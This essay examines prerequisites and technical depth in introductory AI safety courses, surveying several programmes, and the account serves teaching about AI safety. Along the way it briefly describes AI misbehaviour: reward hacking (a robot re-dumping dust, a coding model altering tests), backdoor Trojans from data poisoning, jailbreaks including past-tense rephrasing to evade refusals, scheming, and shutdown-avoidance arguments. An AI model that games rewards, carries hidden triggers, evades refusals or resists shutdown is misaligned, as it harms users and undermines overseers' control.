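# Technical prerequisites and mathematical depth in introductory AI safety courses

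## Prerequisites and levels of technical depth

AI safety is the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, by accident or through misuse. Universities and student groups now offer introductory courses, meaning first courses in AI safety. Some are open to students from any department, while others require previous study of machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs improve from data instead of following hand-written rules.

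Suppose a law student and a machine learning student both apply to an introductory AI safety course. The law student wants to work on liability for AI accidents but has done no mathematics since school and has never programmed. The machine learning student has built image classifiers and taken statistics courses but has never read a court judgment. The teacher can turn the law student away, require them to take other courses first, teach both without formulas, or split the class. Such mixed classes do occur. *Learnings from AI safety course so far* describes one that included scientists, engineers and law students, both undergraduate and graduate.

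*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) into malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks; malfunctions, which range from unreliable answers to loss of human control; and systemic risks, such as disruption of labour markets. Introductory courses cover a selection of these risks and the proposed remedies. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) has a fairly representative range of topics, including alignment (making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend); interpretability (studying what happens inside a model); tests for dangerous abilities; the supervision of AI systems by people or weaker systems; and law and policy, from tort liability to American export controls. *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025) also has sessions on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model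 past its safeguards) and military uses. A law student can follow some of this material immediately. The rest draws on a fairly small body of mathematics and machine learning, which is the subject of teachers' disagreements about prerequisites.

### The knowledge in dispute

Nanda and Smith wrote a guide for people who want to enter mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out piece by piece how a model computes its outputs. It lists the prerequisites as linear algebra, probability, calculus, Python programming, and machine learning, especially the transformer. The guide is meant for one research specialism, but teachers' entry requirements cover much the same subjects.

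Linear algebra deals with vectors and matrices. A vector is a list of numbers, and models represent every word or image as one. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so the dot product of (2, 1) and (3, 4) is 2×3 + 1×4 = 10. For vectors of a fixed length, the dot product is largest when they point the same way and zero when they are at right angles, so it can measure similarity. Interpretability researchers use it to look for a direction inside a model that separates two kinds of input, such as true and false statements, and then score a new statement by its dot product with that direction. A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. Each entry of the output is the dot product of one row with the input. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 1) turns (2, 1) into (1, 3). Beyond this arithmetic, Nanda and Smith want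 students to see a matrix as a map between spaces, and a space as a geometric object with no privileged set of axes.

The most important probability concept for a first course is expected value, the average outcome when each possibility is weighted by its probability. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one request in 5,000 and receives 20,000 requests a day, the expected number of dangerous answers is four a day. Similarly, a one per cent chance of 1,000 injuries has the same expected value as ten certain injuries. Whether a regulator should treat those two cases alike is a separate question, and a law student may well have more to say about it.

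Training changes the adjustable numbers in a model, called weights, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The gradient, a concept from calculus, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight rises. For a model with a single weight w and the loss (w − 3)², at w = 5 the loss is 4 and the gradient, 2(w − 3), is also 4. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.1, w becomes 5 − 0.1×4 = 4.6 and the loss drops to 2.56. After enough steps w settles close to 3. Developers do this for billions of weights at once, using backpropagation to find each weight's gradient. Nanda and Smith want students to recognise backpropagation as the chain rule of school calculus applied to functions of many variables.

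The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the same report, defines a neural network as a mathematical structure of interconnected nodes that process and learn from data. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products (a dot product again) and passes on the sum, in many designs replacing a negative sum with zero. With weights (0.5, −1), such a node passes on 0.5 for the inputs (3, 1) and zero for the inputs (1, 2), because their weighted sum is −1.5. Engineers stack nodes in layers, with each layer working on the outputs of the one before, and deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers. Because the weights come from training rather than from a programmer, nobody can tell what the network is for by reading the program, which is a large part of why alignment is a research problem.

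Most modern general-purpose models use a network design called the transformer. A transformer language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, and writes a paragraph by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. After "The keys to the cabinet", it should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the singular "cabinet" is closer than "keys". To do this, "keys" has to count for more than "cabinet", which transformers achieve through attention. For each position, the model scores the earlier tokens using dot products between vectors and draws more information from those with higher scores.

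Reinforcement learning gets its training signal from a different source. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent that learns by repeated trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. For example, a cleaning robot might earn a point for every gram of dust it picks up. Over many trials, it does more of whatever earned points. If it once happens to empty its bag onto the carpet and clean up the same dust again, it will learn to repeat this because it raises its score. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, and a student can understand it from an example like this without technical prerequisites.

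Nobody can write down a scoring rule for "a helpful answer", so developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model towards outputs that a learned model of human preferences scores highly, and this learned model acts as the reward function (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, 2023). For example, if a user asks about chest pain, one answer might explain the warning signs and send the user to a doctor, while another confidently gives a wrong diagnosis. People who see both pick the better one. Developers train a reward model on many thousands of such choices until its scores agree with them, and then train the language model to earn high scores. The reward model's scores can differ from what people would think on reflection, so the language model can learn to give answers that score well but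 that people would not prefer if they thought about them more. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers this problem, called overoptimisation, in the same chapter as RLHF, along with a formula that includes a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Teachers differ on whether beginners need that formula.

### Conceptual, mathematical and practical levels

A teacher can present any of these ideas at three levels, which differ in what students can do afterwards. Gradient descent is a good example.

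At the conceptual level, the teacher uses words, diagrams and examples, without formulas or code. Students learn to explain that training gradually moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and to predict problems when the loss measures the wrong thing. At the mathematical level, students read formulas and calculate with them. Given the loss (w − 3)² and a step size of 1.1, they can calculate that one training step moves w from 5 to 0.6, farther from the minimum at 3, and conclude that training with steps this large will never settle. At the practical level, students train, change or test a model themselves. When the loss rises instead of falling, they have to find out whether the cause is the step size, the data or a mistake in their code.

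Students don't all go through these levels in the same order. A student with a prepared program can retrain a small language model without being able to read the formula behind it, and many mathematicians could derive the formula but have never debugged a training run. *Can You Teach Me To Machine Learn?* (Sulmont, Patitsas and Cooperstock, 2019) reports interviews with ten instructors who taught machine learning to students without a background in computer science or statistics. The instructors said students found it easy to trace a simple algorithm or run a ready-made one, but hard to choose a model, tune it and judge its performance. So the practical level includes some of the easiest tasks for a beginner and some of the hardest. The interviews were short, averaging 21 minutes, and recorded only what instructors believed about their students. But the paper also reviews an earlier case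 study of a master's course with a similar result, in which students found programming the algorithms easier than comparing them with statistical tests.

Education researchers often use Bloom's revised taxonomy, a scale that runs from remembering and understanding through applying and analysing to evaluating and creating. This scale is separate from the three levels of technical depth. For example, a law student who explains why an argument about liability fails is evaluating at the conceptual level, while a machine learning student who copies out a derivation is remembering at the mathematical level.

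### Why depth and prerequisites are separate choices

A course without entry requirements can still reach technical depth if it uses class time to teach the background students lack. Teachers often talk as if this were impossible, and most such courses are shallow. *From Understanding to Creation* (Shehu, 2026) reviewed general AI courses for students of all majors and found that nearly all chose breadth over depth. In those courses, lecturers described how people build and test a model, but students never did it.

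A course can assume little background and still go deep on one topic. *Machine Learning for Non-Majors* presents a module for psychology students who knew statistics but had gaps in mathematics and computing, and aims for a "white box" understanding of how an algorithm works. Shehu went further, requiring no background and having students build and defend their own AI projects, though the evidence that they reached the top level of Bloom's taxonomy is her own grading. Conversely, a seminar could admit only people with a machine learning degree and then spend each week on a different policy question, without examining how a model works. Depth can also vary from week to week within a course that has demanding prerequisites. Barak requires proficiency with proofs, but one of his sessions covers the economic effects of AI, where proofs are of limited use.

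Limited time links the choice of prerequisites to the choice of technical depth. If a law student is to calculate a gradient step by hand, the course has to teach the necessary calculus, which in a twelve-week course leaves fewer weeks for interpretability or governance. When the course length and students' hours are fixed, a teacher can choose any two of low entry requirements, deep treatment and wide coverage, but has to give up some of the third.

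### Stated and effective prerequisites

A stated prerequisite is knowledge that a course page lists as required or recommended. An effective prerequisite is knowledge that students need to do the readings and assignments, whether or not the page lists it. The two often differ, with some pages listing more than students need and others less.

A course with no stated prerequisites can still require technical knowledge, sometimes through its readings. *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), a graduate course at the Fields Institute, sets "no formal prerequisites", but in the second week the lecturer plans to discuss the behaviour of neural networks in the limit of very large width. A law student could register but would be unable to follow that material. *Embodied Artificial Intelligence Safety*, a graduate seminar, has "no strict prerequisites", but the same sentence describes the familiarity the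 teachers hope students will have. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025), a course for the whole community of the University of Texas at Austin, asked lecturers to assume no technical knowledge and to add short technical primers where needed. According to Shehu, its organisers still judged the readings often inaccessible to a general audience.

A course's stated prerequisite can also be well above its effective one. A teacher who requires a full course in linear algebra but uses only the dot product excludes law students who could learn it in an afternoon. Passing a required course also doesn't guarantee that students know the material. Some of the instructors Sulmont and colleagues interviewed attributed their students' trouble with mathematics to having forgotten what they learned in prerequisite courses.

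AI tools are also changing the prerequisites. Barak encourages students to use generative AI as much as they can and therefore expects more ambitious projects than in past years. A student who cannot program may now complete an assignment that they once could not have, but if teachers raise their demands to match, the effective prerequisite may shift towards knowing whether the program's results make sense.

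Requirements also take several forms, and they put the burden on different people. The strictest is a compulsory prior course. Barak asks for machine learning at the level of a named undergraduate course at Harvard or MIT, plus probability, information theory and the ability to train a basic neural network. For the law student, that means a year or more of study before the first lecture on safety. A recommendation is milder. Geiping (2026), in *AI Safety*, tells master's students that earlier coursework in deep learning or language models "is helpful". Students can ignore this advice, but they have to judge their own readiness and may judge it badly. One instructor interviewed by Sulmont and colleagues taught journalism students who were "self-identified as not able to do math". Such students may think even a mild recommendation excludes them.

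An entry assignment tests applicants' skills directly. Applicants to Barak's course had to submit a "homework zero" a month before the first lecture, in which they reproduced a variant of a published experiment on emergent misalignment (Windows on Theory, *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, 2025). Emergent misalignment is the finding that a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. In principle, such a test is open to a self-taught law student who lacks the usual prerequisite courses. But the staff also considered applicants' interest and background, as a teaching assistant recalls in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, and enrollment was capped, so the assignment served partly to limit numbers.

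A bridging module is a short unit, before the start or in the first weeks, in which the course itself teaches the machine learning or mathematics that students lack. MIT AI Alignment opens with a self-paced unit on neural networks, transformers and backpropagation. UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) included a deep learning refresher in the first lecture, and Stanford (2024) had an optional recap in the first week. A single session can remind students of machine learning they have already studied, but someone who has never met a derivative needs to be taught for the first time, which takes longer. A course that offers only a recap therefore keeps most of its effective prerequisite.

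Some teachers set no prerequisites. An introductory class on AI governance at the Harvard Kennedy School, for example, is meant for students of law, computer science, social science and policy. Many who teach AI safety would extend that rule to the whole subject, because they think the harms concern every discipline and the main ideas can be explained with words and examples. Others want students to learn machine learning first, because without it they have to take every claim about how models behave on trust. A third group asks for more mathematics than most machine learning courses contain, because they expect theory to outlast the present generation of systems. A fourth group divides the material into levels or parallel tracks, so that law students and machine learning students can both enrol without facing the same demands.

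## The case for courses open to every discipline

Teachers who set no prerequisites usually start from the fact that many kinds of people make decisions about AI. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, has written a textbook for readers from any discipline. In its launch post, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), the center called safety "more than just a machine learning problem" and pointed out that policymakers, militaries and competing developers all shape the conditions in which companies build AI. A researcher can discover that a model gives dangerous answers, but making the company publish that finding may take a law and officials to enforce it.

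On 29 September 2026, for example, six American AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to oversee the controls, outside assessments and a board committee to receive the reports. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. *AISN #83*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter of 13 October, suggests that these meetings could be the most important part, because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. Anthropic's chief executive had said that companies would need a narrow government waiver, and a lawsuit already accuses four companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Engineers can design the internal controls, but lawyers are needed to judge whether the companies may lawfully discuss a common pace.

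This shows that AI safety needs lawyers, but a teacher who wants prerequisites could reply that lawyers should learn some machine learning first. Advocates of open courses must therefore also argue that people without technical training can understand the arguments about risk well enough to judge them.

### Following the arguments without calculus

Many of these arguments come from outside machine learning. The Center for AI Safety's textbook has a chapter on collective action problems, which uses game theory to explain why companies might take risks that none of them wants to take. Suppose two companies each choose whether to test a model thoroughly or rush its release. If both test, each gains 3. If only one rushes, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. If both rush, each gains 1. Each company gains more by rushing, whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both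 rush and gain 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would gain if both tested. Suppose a regulator then fines any company that rushes 2 points. Rushing now yields 2 instead of 3 if the rival tests, and −1 instead of 0 if the rival rushes, so both companies test.

Students need only subtraction to follow this, and a law student can see several weaknesses in it. The regulator has to detect a rushed release, prove it in court and collect the fine. The payoffs may also be wrong, for instance if customers avoid companies with a record of accidents. A machine learning student's experience building image classifiers is no advantage here.

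The argument that a capable AI system might resist human control is also mostly verbal. One premise, the orthogonality thesis, is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Another, instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different goals would have reasons to seek some of the same means. For example, a system that schedules trains and a system that looks for new antibiotics would both do better with more computing power, and neither could achieve its goal if switched off. A philosophy student can object that having a reason to avoid shutdown is different from acting on it, and that a system that handles one short task at a time may have no long-term plans for a shutdown to interrupt.

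However, whether today's models form such plans is an empirical question, and students who haven't studied machine learning have to rely on what researchers report. So the case for open courses is strong for disputes about the logic of an argument, the incentives of companies or the value of an outcome, and weaker for disputes about what is happening inside a particular model.

### Access and later choices

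Another argument for open courses is fairness. A requirement like Barak's can exclude students who might be able to do the work but never had the chance to take the right courses, because their schools taught no programming or their degrees left no room for electives. Earlier differences in access to computing courses then affect who can study AI safety.

The effect of a machine learning prerequisite depends on the university. If anyone can take introductory machine learning in their first year, the requirement delays a committed student by a term or two. If the computing department reserves that course for its own majors, the requirement excludes nearly everyone else. Even when an introductory AI safety course is open to all students, some research groups will still want experienced programmers.

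Open courses also let students find out early whether they want to study the technical side. A psychology student who becomes interested in interpretability in the second year still has time to take linear algebra, but might never hear of interpretability if the course required the mathematics first. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course*, which runs over five Monday evenings in November and December 2026, is partly for students who want to see the whole field "before picking a lane". It requires no technical background, and the organisation offers a separate programme on technical fundamentals.

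### The AGI Safety Fundamentals reading groups

Many of today's open courses descend from AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could do most intellectual work about as well as people. The course began in Cambridge Effective Altruism, a local group in a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Its organisers later founded a non-profit, BlueDot Impact, to run it. Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, designed the alignment curriculum.

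In the February to April 2023 round, participants spent eight weeks reading and meeting weekly online in small groups with a facilitator, then four weeks on a project. The course took about four hours a week. The organisers grouped participants by their experience of machine learning and knowledge of AI safety. They most wanted people who could go into technical alignment research, such as software engineers and students in technical subjects, but expected 25–50 per cent of participants to have other backgrounds.

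*AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (2023), a set of notes on what is almost certainly the same round, lists the weekly topics. After an optional introduction to machine learning, the course covered artificial general intelligence, rewards that fail to capture what designers want, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behaviour in other situations. The next two weeks covered scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check. The last topics were interpretability, the theory of agents, and governance. According to the notes, the optional introduction took about 165 minutes and each of the next three weeks took 80 to 95, so beginners faced their heaviest week before the course officially started.

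By October 2024, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course* had grown to about five hours a week and had more than 2,000 alumni. Its organisers wrote on the course page that general programming and machine learning skills were "not hard prerequisites", but warned that the course wouldn't teach them. The course was intended for people with machine learning experience, people with a technical background, managers of technical researchers and students considering a technical safety career. The organisers encouraged everyone else to apply, but directed government policymakers to their governance course. A law student could therefore apply without knowing machine learning, but had to win a place in a course designed mainly for future researchers.

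That page also has testimonials relevant to the argument about later choices. Jun Shern Chan, a research contractor at OpenAI, credits the course with helping him leave a job in robotics for full-time alignment research. Kendrea Beers, a fellow at a security think tank, says it gave her the background to join the AI safety and governance communities. The organisers chose these testimonials, so they don't show how often such changes happen. Chan also already worked in a technical field, so his story is better evidence that reading groups redirect engineers than that they turn psychology students into engineers.

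BlueDot's governance course gave newcomers more of the machine learning they needed. The curriculum from BlueDot Impact (2023) opened with an introduction to machine learning and ended with ways to contribute through policy work, strategy research and technical governance. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (2023) lists 100 minutes of material for the first week. The readings included Ben Buchanan's essay on the "AI triad" of algorithms, data and computing power, which explains machine learning in terms a national security official can use. For example, a government can restrict exports of chips much more easily than the spread of an algorithm.

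BlueDot also let student societies and workplace groups run the curriculum themselves using public session plans, which is one reason the format has spread. MIT AI Alignment still uses the name AI Safety Fundamentals for its eight-week reading group, which in summer 2026 assigned no work outside the weekly meetings. BlueDot now offers a sequence of courses, and the Montréal group follows the curriculum of one of them.

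### The Center for AI Safety's textbook and courses

The Center for AI Safety designed its course for a non-technical audience. The eight-chapter textbook begins with catastrophic risks and the basics of AI, then covers the safety of individual systems, safety engineering, complex systems, machine ethics, collective action problems and governance. Most of its theory comes from older subjects such as engineering and economics. A student of public administration, for example, may already know some safety engineering, which is the study of how hospitals, power stations and other organisations prevent accidents.

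An open course can therefore include formal reasoning. Bargaining theory and risk analysis use models and numbers, but students need only school arithmetic to start. The authors also expect these frameworks to stay useful as AI changes, because they apply to people, companies and states as well as to AI systems.

The online course announced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* (2024) ran from July to October 2024. The organisers planned an introductory meeting, eight weeks on the curriculum and four weeks on a personal project. Each curriculum week included two to three hours of preparation and a two-hour discussion. The textbook covers the risks before machine learning, but the course reversed this order, teaching how AI systems work in the first week and catastrophic risks in the second. The organisers considered an advanced track that would skip both weeks.

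In October 2026, the newsletter issue that covered the White House accord also announced *Introduction to AI Safety*, a free course on the online platform Coursera. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, developed the course. On the website for his textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), he describes it as an abridged and updated version of the book for students, practitioners and others. Its three modules cover what AI can do and what drives its progress, the main risks, and governance strategies.

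In July, UNESCO had launched its own free, nine-hour Coursera course on the ethics of AI. According to FE News' *UNESCO launches first free course on Coursera*, it also requires no advanced technical knowledge, and in its projects students turn principles such as privacy and transparency into decisions and policies. Its subject differs somewhat from that of Hendrycks's course, whose syllabus includes AI systems escaping human control and competition between developers.

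### A philosophy department's course

In autumn 2023 the philosopher Eleni Angelou taught a course on AI risk and safety called "Philosophy and the Challenge of the Future". The philosophy department offered it to students of every subject, and their majors ranged from computer science to psychology. Angelou assumed no knowledge of how AI works and didn't expect a strong background in philosophy.

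The fifteen-week course began with the foundations of AI, machine learning and deep learning, and the abilities of current models. Students then spent four weeks on what is at stake, the risks, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and cooperation between people and machines. Two weeks on value learning and goals covered the orthogonality thesis. The following weeks covered the singularity (the idea that AI progress could become explosive), machine consciousness, the ethics of high-risk technology and obligations to future people. Technical alignment came in week 14 and governance in week 15. Angelou planned to recommend the AGI Safety Fundamentals course near the end, in case some students wanted a career in AI safety research, so she was using the philosophy course as a first step towards more technical study.

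When she posted the syllabus online, one reader advised her to add more technical alignment, forecasting and governance, and to include less material from effective altruism. The reader suggested a long report on how a model might learn to please its trainers while pursuing other aims, and a quantitative model of when powerful AI might arrive. Students could read parts of either without knowing machine learning, but a teacher would have to spend class time on the background. Her course has little room for that because it gives technical alignment only one week, just before the end.

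Angelou continued to teach a version of the course at Queens College. In her descriptions of *Phil 122, Queens College, City University of New York, Fall 2024* and the Spring 2025 course, she still places it at the intersection of philosophy and AI and says that it deals with "theoretical and technical challenges" in making AI safe and aligned with human values.

### How much machine learning the courses teach

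All these courses teach some machine learning, but usually not much. In the 2023 governance course it took up 100 of the 695 minutes of core material, about a seventh. In the Center for AI Safety's 2024 course it was one of eight weekly topics, and Angelou spent three of fifteen weeks on AI and its abilities. Judging by the materials and week plans, nearly all of this teaching was conceptual. The Center for AI Safety calls its textbook chapter on AI "accessible and non-mathematical".

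*AI Toolkit* (2025) describes a course from outside AI safety that goes further. The computer scientist Lisa Meeden and the philosopher Krista Thomason developed and taught Ethics and Technology together at Swarthmore College. Students could enter with an introductory course in either computer science or philosophy. The course began with primers on both ethics and AI, and students wrote philosophy papers and completed AI labs. The labs used notebooks, which combine explanations with code that students can run and change.

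| Course | Machine learning taught | Level |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, alignment (early 2023) | Optional unit of about 165 minutes before the course | Mostly conceptual |
| AI governance course (2023) | First of eight weeks, 100 minutes of material | Conceptual |
| AI Safety, Ethics and Society (2024) | One of eight weekly topics | Conceptual |
| Introduction to AI Safety on Coursera (2026) | Abilities of AI and drivers of progress, in the first of three modules | Conceptual |
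| Philosophy and the Challenge of the Future (2023) | First three of fifteen weeks, including the abilities of current models | Conceptual |
| Ethics and Technology, Swarthmore | An opening primer and labs | Practical, with prepared notebooks |

The Swarthmore course requires one previous course, so it isn't fully open, but a philosophy student can meet that requirement without any computing. The humanities students found the notebooks accessible, and the computer science students stayed engaged but wanted more technical work. One student wished the class had built neural networks "with slightly less hand holding", but still felt that the course had given them a good understanding of how machine learning works. These are students' impressions, and they don't show how much the class could do without the prepared code.

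### Students who cannot check technical claims

The most serious objection is that students without a technical background have to accept too much on trust. If a paper reports that a model deceived its users in 12 per cent of trials, a law student can ask what counted as deception, who wrote the prompts and whether the trials resembled ordinary use. These are good questions that machine learning students sometimes forget to ask. But the law student can't rerun the trials, and probably wouldn't notice if a mistake in the scoring code had produced the 12 per cent.

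Lack of technical detail can also make students' ethical arguments vague. In the first assignment of Shehu's prerequisite-free AI course, students analysed how an AI technology affected the storage, exchange, security and privacy of information. Only 10 per cent of submissions traced a specific technical decision, such as the choice of training data, to a specific ethical outcome. Because this was a first assignment, the result mainly shows where such students start and is weak evidence of what they can learn in an open course.

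One-sided readings make the problem worse. A reader of Angelou's 2023 syllabus, who mostly agreed with its outlook, worried that nearly all the required texts came from a single intellectual community. The reader wrote that students should be able to tell facts that almost nobody disputes from claims that the teacher believes but colleagues would reject. Machine learning students can sometimes do this from their own knowledge, but newcomers usually can't. The online provider Lens Academy took the same risk by building an introductory course around one book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. In a comment on *Reflections on Lens Academy*, Lens Academy's founder concedes that the book "isn't perfect" but thinks it makes a fairly compelling introductory case.

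Defenders of open courses can reply that everyone in the field depends on testimony. Even a machine learning student can't retrain a commercial model and has to trust the company's account of how it trained the model. Judges regularly weigh expert evidence they couldn't have produced by looking at the experts' methods, their interests and how far other experts agree, and students can learn to do the same. This reply has merit, but a machine learning student can repeat many experiments on a small model and has a better sense of which results are surprising than a student without that training.

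Teachers can reduce the gap by saying which claims are contested and assigning the best critics. When another reader suggested adding sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun to Angelou's syllabus, others agreed that students should know these views exist, but doubted that the best-known critics had made careful arguments. A teacher then has to choose between the most influential critics and the most rigorous ones. The rigorous ones are more useful to students who can't check the technical claims themselves, because those students can at least compare two careful arguments. Labs like Swarthmore's also help, by letting students watch a small network learn and see how it responds to a change.

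### Teachers without a technical background

Teachers of open courses often come from philosophy, law or politics and may not know much machine learning. In *AI & Philosophy Readings for Undergraduate Courses*, a discussion on the philosophy website Daily Nous, one contributor recommends Andrew Glassner's *Deep Learning: A Visual Approach* as background on machine learning and language models. A philosopher who works through such a book can explain gradient descent in words, but would find it much harder to answer a machine learning student who asks whether a particular interpretability result would hold for a larger model.

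Some courses divide the teaching among several people. At Swarthmore, a computer scientist and a philosopher share the course, so each can correct the other. At the University of Texas at Austin, lecturers from across the university gave the fourteen lectures of *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society*, with help from a project manager and specialists in course design. Both arrangements take more staff time than an ordinary course, and a series with many lecturers needs someone to keep the level consistent. BlueDot used a common curriculum with expert facilitators for small groups, which cost roughly £600 per participant in 2024.

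The objection also applies to computer scientists. A machine learning lecturer who spends a week on liability or export controls is as far outside their field as a philosopher explaining backpropagation, but few people ask whether that lecturer is qualified to teach law. Reilly's course on the politics and policy of AI assumes no previous knowledge of political science, public policy, AI or computer science. On this view, every teacher of AI safety needs help with part of the syllabus. How much this matters depends on which part students will rely on afterwards. A future official can do a lot with a sound grasp of liability and a rough idea of how models are trained, but a future alignment researcher will need a teacher who can find the mistakes in their code.

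## The case for requiring machine learning first

In 2022, two years before it published its textbook for every discipline, the Center for AI Safety released Introduction to ML Safety, a course for people who already knew machine learning. Dan Hendrycks spent eight months preparing it. He and his colleagues regarded AGI Safety Fundamentals as the best conceptual overview available, but they knew of no course on experimental safety research, in which people train and test models to see whether a safety method works. Newcomers to that research mostly got a list of papers and posts, which made it hard to learn what others had already done. The existing introductions also lacked the lectures and assignments that a university department would expect. Most assumed readers were open to the idea that AI could cause human extinction, but many machine learning researchers weren't, so the course ended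 with an assignment in which students judged the arguments for that risk themselves.

The course opened with a review of deep learning, and students then programmed methods for making models robust, wrote a detector for unusual inputs and searched for Trojans. A Trojan is behaviour that an attacker hides in a model by poisoning its training data. For example, a model that screens job applications might work normally but approve any application that contains a certain phrase. A student can understand the danger from that example, but has to run a detector to learn how often it misses Trojans or raises false alarms.

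For an eight-week online round in spring 2023, *Intro to ML Safety* (2023) lists three prerequisites: familiarity with deep learning, for instance from a college course; linear algebra or introductory statistics; and multivariable calculus. The organisers set weekly coding tasks and offered a review lecture so that applicants could check their level. They advised people who were unsure to apply anyway.

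### Papers and experiments from the first week

Alignment researchers write mainly for one another and seldom explain what a loss is or what it means to fine-tune a model (continue training it on new examples). In autumn 2025 Barak assigned five papers to read before his second session, on how developers train language models. A student who knows gradient descent can read most of an alignment paper in an evening and use the class to discuss whether the evidence is convincing. A law student would first have to look up much of the vocabulary, and would face the same problem with the next paper.

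Prepared students can also start research immediately. Chooi, Siwek and Wang, who took the Harvard course, describe a first week of reading and online comments, a lecture by Barak and then an experiment by a fellow student. Barak hoped for an experiment every week. His idea for the second week was to find out which famous name works best in the instruction "You are X". The program would keep a score for each of 10,000 names and pick names at random, favoring those with higher scores.

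Suppose there are three names, each with a score of 0 and a one-in-three chance of being picked. The program picks the first name and the model answers a test question correctly, which earns a reward of 1. A basic policy-gradient rule with a step size of 1 then raises the first name's score by one minus its probability, and lowers each other name's score by that name's probability. The scores become 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33. Because the chance of picking a name is proportional to e raised to its score, the first name's chance rises from 33 to 58 per cent. Developers train language models with more elaborate versions of this rule. A student who has studied probability and derivatives can follow the example in a few minutes and go on to the more interesting question of whether the first name was better or just lucky.

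Barak worried that groups wouldn't have time to do anything useful, but the results pleasantly surprised him, according to *Learnings from AI safety course so far*. He also valued the failures, because researchers usually hear only about the finished product. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, groups of about four gave ungraded 15-minute presentations nearly every week. The head teaching assistant liked the format but thought it needed more guidance and some credit for the work.

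The graded assignments were also experimental. Midway through the term, students reproduced one of five published results with a small change, such as a different model or dataset. They then wrote a research paper of five to ten pages. In one project published by Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025), four students investigated how subliminal learning works, a recently discovered effect in which one model passes hidden traits to another. For example, a model that likes owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists comes to like owls too. Barak's staff had selected able applicants, so the project is better evidence of what prepared students can do in a term than of what the course taught them.

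This kind of work suits the course's emphasis on measurement. In his introduction on Windows on Theory, Barak argued that safety is hard to measure because it involves worst cases and behaviour such as cheating, which is hard to define. For example, a researcher might measure how often a coding model cheats by counting the times it changes the tests instead of repairing the program. That count would miss programs written to return only the answers the tests expect. Students who have built such a measure and found its flaws are more likely to question others they read about.

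Students in Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025), an advanced seminar taught by Peter Henderson, debated research papers. From the second week, two panels met in each class. In each panel, one student summarised a paper in at most eight minutes, two defended it as if they were conference reviewers arguing for its acceptance, and two attacked it. Critics who found the experiments unconvincing had to say which ones were missing. The other students scored the paper before and after the debate to see whether the arguments had changed anyone's mind. Each student joined two panels, and the debates made up 35 per cent of the grade.

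One paper on the reading list tests whether models that refuse a harmful request still refuse when it is rephrased in the past tense. A law student could question how the researchers judged harm, but a student who knows machine learning could also propose retraining the models to refuse harmful requests in the past tense, and predict that they might then start refusing harmless questions about history. Henderson's course description names no prerequisite, but a critic who can't design an experiment will struggle to do what he asks.

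Technical preparation alone doesn't make students critical, though. In Harvard's official evaluation (2025), one student complained that Barak's course took the industry's current safety research "as gospel" and suggested that putting nearly every session on YouTube discouraged controversy. Barak works at OpenAI, which he disclosed on the course page as a potential conflict of interest. According to the teaching assistant's summary of a second survey, students fairly strongly wanted more time to question guest speakers. Princeton's format has an advantage here because it assigns two students in every debate to disagree.

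### The cost in class time

Barak's 2025 course had 13 sessions of two and three-quarter hours. Spending three sessions on gradient descent, neural networks and transformers would have taken up 23 per cent of the course. To make room, he might have had to drop jailbreaks, scheming (when a model secretly pursues its own aims) and interpretability.

Three sessions wouldn't have been enough for beginners either. They add up to about eight hours, compared with 39 for a machine learning course with three hours of lectures a week for 13 weeks. The class would have lost nearly a quarter of its safety material, and the beginners would still have had only a fifth of the usual preparation.

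Teaching the background in class also takes time from students who don't need it. In a class of 60 in which 15 people are new to machine learning, three background sessions give the beginners about 124 hours of useful teaching in total, but use about 371 hours of the other 45 students' time, mostly on material they already know.

This calculation somewhat overstates the saving, because prepared students need some background too. Barak spent his second session on language model training, and one student still wanted more technical content. UC San Diego spent its first week on foundations. After the refresher, students made a deep learning program "from scratch" by describing it to an AI tool, and the next class covered prompting, with mathematics and code. If a prepared class needs one session of background, a teacher who requires machine learning saves two sessions out of 13, or 15 per cent.

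Teachers can also have students learn the background outside class. A student who knows machine learning but hasn't studied transformers could probably catch up in eight hours before the term, but one who has never seen a derivative might need 100. Students in the Harvard evaluation reported an average of 5.5 hours of coursework a week outside class, or about 71 hours over 13 weeks, so 100 hours is more than all the homework in the course. Preparatory reading therefore works well for small gaps, and the case for a prerequisite depends on the large ones.

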